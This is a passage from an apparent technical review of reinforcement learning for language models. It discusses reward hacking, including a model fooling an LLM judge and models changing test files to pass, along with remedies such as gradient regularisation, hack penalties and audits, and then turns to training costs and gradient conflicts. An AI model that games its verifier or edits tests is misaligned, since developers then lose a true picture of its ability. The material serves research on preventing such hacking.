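In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters learned grade-school mathematics with a small language model as judge. The gradient grew sharply as the model began to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. They report that the method outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, which also included training on human preferences and on mathematics with rule-based rewards. They also find that periodically replacing the reference model of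 a KL penalty leads to flatter regions where the reward is more accurate. Replacing the reference model may therefore have helped DeepSeek-AI beyond loosening the constraint.

The supporting theory is narrower than the experiments. It assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text well. The researchers also do not show that the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong. In the toy policy, if a single answer with probability p earns the reward, the gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore slows a hack while it is becoming more likely, but has almost no effect once the policy nearly always uses it. A hack that works on every prompt, such as the empty colouring, can be a very flat optimum.

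Moya and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the verifier accepts every answer. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the penalty has no effect, no matter how many answers are wrong. In a small one-step decision task with a neural policy, they also found that hacks became more common under both gradient regularisation and ordinary training. Gradient regularisation is most likely to help when a hack depends on a fragile trick, such as formatting that confuses a judge, and least likely to help when the verifier has a simple, general gap.

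### Penalising hacks and auditing answers

Methods that add information about correctness have reduced hacking the most among these experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, every hack involves changing a file, so comparing files detects it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 during RL on the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had trained on the contaminated examples. The penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and continued to rise.

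Telling the model in the prompt not to change the tests also brought hacking below 20%, but it damaged performance on the real task. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and levelled off near 40% with the milder one. A low hack rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a remedy works, since a model that fails every task without cheating also has a low hack rate.

The penalty is weak on problems the model can't solve, because a hack that earns 0.25 still earns more than a failure. If a group of eight contains one such hack and seven failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of +2.65, the same as without the penalty. The hack's advantage becomes negative only if at least two of the other answers are correct, or at least six if the hack earns 0.75. Giving detected hacks no reward would remove this problem.

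Most hacks are harder to detect than a changed file. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and sets their reward to zero. A hack then receives 0.10 on average, more than a failed attempt does, so training can reinforce it on an unsolvable problem. Leaving the detected hacks out of the update would not solve this, because the remaining 10% would still receive full reward. A reward of −0.2 for each detected hack would bring the average to −0.08, but a harsher penalty also more strongly discourages honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

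Moya and colleagues make different use of audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their projected audit correction finds the direction in parameter space that most quickly lowers the probability of the audited hacks. It then removes the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update. Since a small step along the corrected direction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. If the audits cover only a random quarter of the accepted answers, each hack they find can count four times to make up for those they miss.

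They tested the correction on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where copying a hint earned the reward.

| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

This is by far the largest improvement in correctness in any of these studies, and it held on average over five random seeds. However, the conditions were favourable, because the audits were always right, the task was small, and supervised training had included as many correct answers as hacks, so the model had already learned an alternative to hacking.

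Without such an alternative, the projection removes the correction completely. If every accepted answer to a problem is a hack, lowering the probability of hacks is the same as lowering the probability of acceptance, which the method does not allow. An audit can still help if developers use it to withdraw the reward, but the model then has nothing to learn from on that problem until it samples an honest solution or trains on a demonstration of one.

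## What the added losses cost in training speed

A supervised loss or a KL penalty can slow training in four ways. Each step may need more computation. The model may need more steps to reach a given accuracy. The run may take more hours, which also depends on the hardware and the length of the model's answers. Or the model may end at a lower score, in which case it may never reach the target at the same settings, even with more time. An added loss can make one of these worse and another better. If replay adds 10% to the computation per step but halves the number of steps needed, the run takes 45% less computation.

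ModeBench has the most complete measurements, and two other papers add evidence on combined losses. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with RL and self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra advice in its prompt. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPU hours of several ways to combine RL with demonstrations. The table lists the measurements from these three papers and from MIFO and Klear-Reasoner, which were discussed earlier.

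| Study | Computation per step | Steps to a given accuracy | Time | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Training time | Some learning curves | Hours per run | Yes |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | Time per policy update | Some learning curves | Estimated | Yes |
| Yuan, Xiao and colleagues | No | No | GPU hours | Yes |
| Yuan, Chen and colleagues (MIFO) | No | Only for RL and supervised training separately | No | Yes |
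| Su, Pan and colleagues (Klear-Reasoner) | No | No | No | After 100 steps |

None of these studies compares methods at equal wall-clock time.

### Computation per step

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations and training on it about 6N. A new rollout therefore costs 8N per token. A replayed example costs 6N, because the model doesn't have to generate it again. With 16 rollouts per step and k replayed examples of the same length, replay increases computation by

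6k / (16 × 8)

This is 14% for three examples and 75% for 16, the most that a ModeBench buffer can hold.

ModeBench's algorithm runs replay at every update once any buffer contains an answer, so the estimate doesn't need to be lowered for skipped updates. But most buffers are far from full. The smallest model's buffers hold 1.15 to 6.88 answers on average, which corresponds to 5% to 32% more computation.

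Storing only the first correct answer to each prompt would slow training the least, by less than 5%. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that this version achieved about three quarters of full replay's gain in pass@8 and 58% of its gain in PCMD.

The added losses increase training time by a larger percentage if the training program skips silent groups, whose rollouts have no effect on the model. On graph colouring, 86% of groups were silent, so skipping them would remove most of the computation in the RL update. Three replayed examples would then add about 40% to training time instead of 14%.

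A KL penalty requires the reference model to calculate the probability of every token in every rollout, which adds 2N operations per token, or 25%. A separate reference model would also take up between 0.99 and 6.17 gigabytes of memory for the three main ModeBench models, while the largest replay buffer averaged 444 kilobytes.

### Wall-clock time

Replay can increase the time per step by a smaller percentage than it increases the number of operations. A model generates an answer one token at a time but can train on all its tokens at once, so generation often takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. If generation takes 80% of a step's time and training takes 20%, three replayed examples lengthen the step by less than 4%, and 16 lengthen it by 20%.

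D'Aliberti and colleagues timed 25 pairs of runs with the smallest model on the same hardware. Replay increased training time by 2.4% and the duration of the whole job by 1.1%. The full slowdown is probably larger, because the control runs also built the buffers and scored the stored answers, and differed only in setting the replay gradient to zero. The answers were also short, at most 192 tokens, so fixed overheads may have taken up more of each step than they would in long reasoning.

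An added loss can have a larger effect on training time by changing the length of the model's answers. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues list 1,064 GPU hours for RL with an added supervised loss and 616 for LUFFY, which places the demonstration among the rollouts. Both methods used seven rollouts and one demonstration per prompt, so they should need about the same number of operations if their answers are equally long. The added loss probably took more time because it led to very long answers, as Yan and colleagues observed. It also had the lower final score. The comparison gives no GPU hours for RL alone, so it doesn't show how much time the supervised loss added.

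Yuan, Xiao and colleagues propose training one model with RL and another on demonstrations, then adding both sets of parameter changes to the original model. They report using 20 GPU hours, about 3% of what LUFFY used, but this covers only the search for the two mixing weights, not the training of the two models. Training the supervised model alone took 192 GPU hours. Developers could run the two training jobs at the same time, which might let them finish sooner but would not reduce the total computation. The combined model scored 49.3 on the six mathematics tests, well below the 57.0 scored by the corrected baseline of supervised training followed by RL.

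### How an anchor can speed up learning

An anchor can speed up learning by making silent groups less common. D'Aliberti and colleagues checked whether each rollout group was silent in their Dr. GRPO runs with the smallest model. The last column converts their percentages into the number of updates, out of 3,072, that carried information from the verifier.

| Task | Groups with correct and incorrect answers | Updates with a signal |
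|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 14.4% | 442 |
| Countdown | 14.0% | 430 |
| Python | 1.5% | 46 |
| Algebra | 36.4% | 1,118 |
| Ingredients | 12.3% | 378 |

Sampling more answers added little signal for the extra computation it required. Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 raised the average share of informative groups only from 16.1% to 18.5%, and pass@8 didn't improve.

Replay can help more because it makes correct answers more likely. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, 7.7% of its groups of 16 contain both correct and incorrect answers. If replay raises the success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%. On problems the model already solves, a higher success rate lowers the share, which falls back to 7.7% at a success rate of 99.5%. D'Aliberti and colleagues report that replay raised the share of informative groups, but they give figures only for runs without it.

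Longer training did not make up for the missing signal. Extending the Dr. GRPO runs from eight passes over the data to 12 increased their time by 44.7%, and average pass@8 went from 0.444 to 0.434. With replay, average pass@8 was 0.748 after eight passes, which took less time than the 12-pass runs. The unstable Python runs contributed to the gap, as their pass@8 fell from 0.338 to 0.182 during the extra passes.

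The learning curves of the single runs with the seven-billion-parameter model suggest that replay's advantage came later in training. On graph colouring, the runs with and without replay were still performing equally well at update 576, but the run without replay later declined. On Countdown, the run without replay levelled off by update 960, while the run with replay kept improving.

### When the two gradients oppose each other

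An added loss can also cancel part of the RL update. Let u be the gradient of the RL loss and v the gradient of the added loss, including its weight. A small step of size η that reduces both losses changes the RL loss by about

−η × (‖u‖² + u · v)

The first term is the progress RL would make alone. If u · v is negative, the gradients point in partly opposite directions and the added loss slows RL down.

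The same loss can speed up training early and slow it down later. In the toy policy, suppose solutions A and B are replayed equally at a weight of 0.10. At the start, when A is at 30% and B at 10%, replay makes accuracy rise 22% faster per small step. When A has reached 80% and B is still at 10%, replay makes accuracy rise 7.5% more slowly. By then replay is lowering A's share to raise B's. This is how an anchor preserves diversity, so some opposition between the gradients is intended.

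Yu, Wang and colleagues found opposing gradients in 48.2% of 2,741 batches from a shopping task. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues report a conflict ratio of about 0.5 throughout joint training on demonstrations. They also found that 45% of the parameters moved in opposite directions in a model trained only with RL and one trained only on demonstrations, which they call severe interference. However, two unrelated gradients would also oppose each other about half the time, so these figures don't show that RL and the added losses conflict more than chance would predict.

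The relative size of the gradients matters more. In Yuan, Xiao and colleagues' comparison, supervised training had changed the parameters about 30 times as much as RL, so an unweighted mixture could easily outweigh what RL learns. In one of the *CORD* experiments, the added gradient was typically about 1% the size of the RL gradient. Even if it had pointed in the opposite direction, it would have slowed RL by only about 1% per step, before any rescaling by the optimiser.

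### Removing the opposing part

*CORD* keeps the RL gradient intact and changes the added gradient only when the two conflict:

new v = v − (u · v / ‖u‖²) × u

For example, if the RL gradient is u = (1, 0) and the added loss's gradient is v = (−0.3, 0.4), their sum is (0.7, 0.4), which gives RL 70% of its normal progress. The rule changes v to (0, 0.4), so the sum becomes (1, 0.4). This restores RL's full progress and keeps the part of the added gradient that doesn't conflict with it. *CGL* (2026) applies the same rule to a supervised loss for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *GTA* (2025), which trains models to classify text, keeps only the RL gradient when the two conflict. Unrelated gradients conflict about half the time, so in that case *GTA* would ignore the supervised examples about half the time.

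The correction would weaken replay's protection only slightly. In the toy policy with A at 80% and B at 10%, equal replay pushes A by −0.30 and B by +0.40. Removing the opposing part changes these pushes to −0.24 and +0.41.

The program has to calculate the two gradients separately. In *CORD*, both losses use the same rollouts, so the separate calculation raises training computation from about 6N to 10N operations per token. A supervised loss on demonstrations or stored answers needs its own pass through the model anyway, so keeping its gradient separate mostly takes extra memory.

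The table shows success rates for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after 150 training iterations. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, and WebShop consists of online shopping tasks. Skill-SD and SDAR are existing methods that add self-distillation to GRPO.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| Skill-SD | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Skill-SD with correction | 77.0% | 69.8% |
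| SDAR | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| SDAR with correction | 76.8% | 68.7% |

Without the correction, the added loss lowered the final score in three of four cases. The correction improved three of the four results and worsened the fourth. With a three-billion-parameter model, the correction improved five of six results by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points and left the sixth almost unchanged. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

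The 15.9-point gain came from GRPO+OPSD, a recipe that Yu, Wang and colleagues left out of the larger test because the gradient of its added loss doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities. The correction may therefore have repaired a loss that provided no useful guidance.

The correction may offset some of the training time it adds by shortening the agent's episodes, since fewer turns require less generation. Late in the training of the larger Skill-SD model on household tasks, episodes with the correction averaged 25.3 turns, compared with 30.7 without it, and had a higher success rate.

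Protecting the added loss instead of RL can do harm, because it removes the part of the RL gradient that opposes the added loss. Giving the added loss a small weight doesn't make the removed part any smaller. In one test with large batches, this correction lowered success by 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) compared with no correction.

An experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues also suggests that RL is sensitive to interference. They set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero at every step. Supervised training caught up with its normal learning curve after about 40 steps and ended 0.7 points lower. RL began to close the gap only after about 110 steps and ended 4.2 points lower.

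### Choosing and changing the weight

In 2023, before RLVR, the team behind the first Qwen models added pretraining text to RL against a reward model to keep the model being trained from losing other skills. They found that too large a weight on the pretraining loss hindered learning from the reward and that too small a weight made little difference, though they gave no figures. They also needed much more pretraining text than RL data. By the operation count above, two tokens of text for every rollout token would increase computation by 150%.

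In RLVR, strong KL penalties have likewise lowered final accuracy, while Klear-Reasoner's differences between supervised weights were too small to identify a best value.

One possible compromise is to lower the added loss's weight during training, as CHORD does for demonstrations. In the toy policy, equal replay keeps narrowing A's lead over B as long as its weight stays above the failure rate, so the weight can fall from just over 0.10 at 90% accuracy to just over 0.01 at 99%. If the weight reached zero while the model still made mistakes, the policy would start concentrating on A again.

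In the ModeBench experiments, RLEP with a growing pool used an adaptive weight that ranged from about 0.01 to 0.48. After the first pass over the data, replay was active in 20% of updates on Python and 93% on ingredients. This version raised average pass@8 by 0.14 over Dr. GRPO, while equal replay at a fixed weight raised it by 0.34. RLEP also replays solutions by frequency, so the changing weight may not explain the difference. A more controlled test would train models on the same loss with fixed and falling weights and record how many hours each run needs to reach the same accuracy and diversity.
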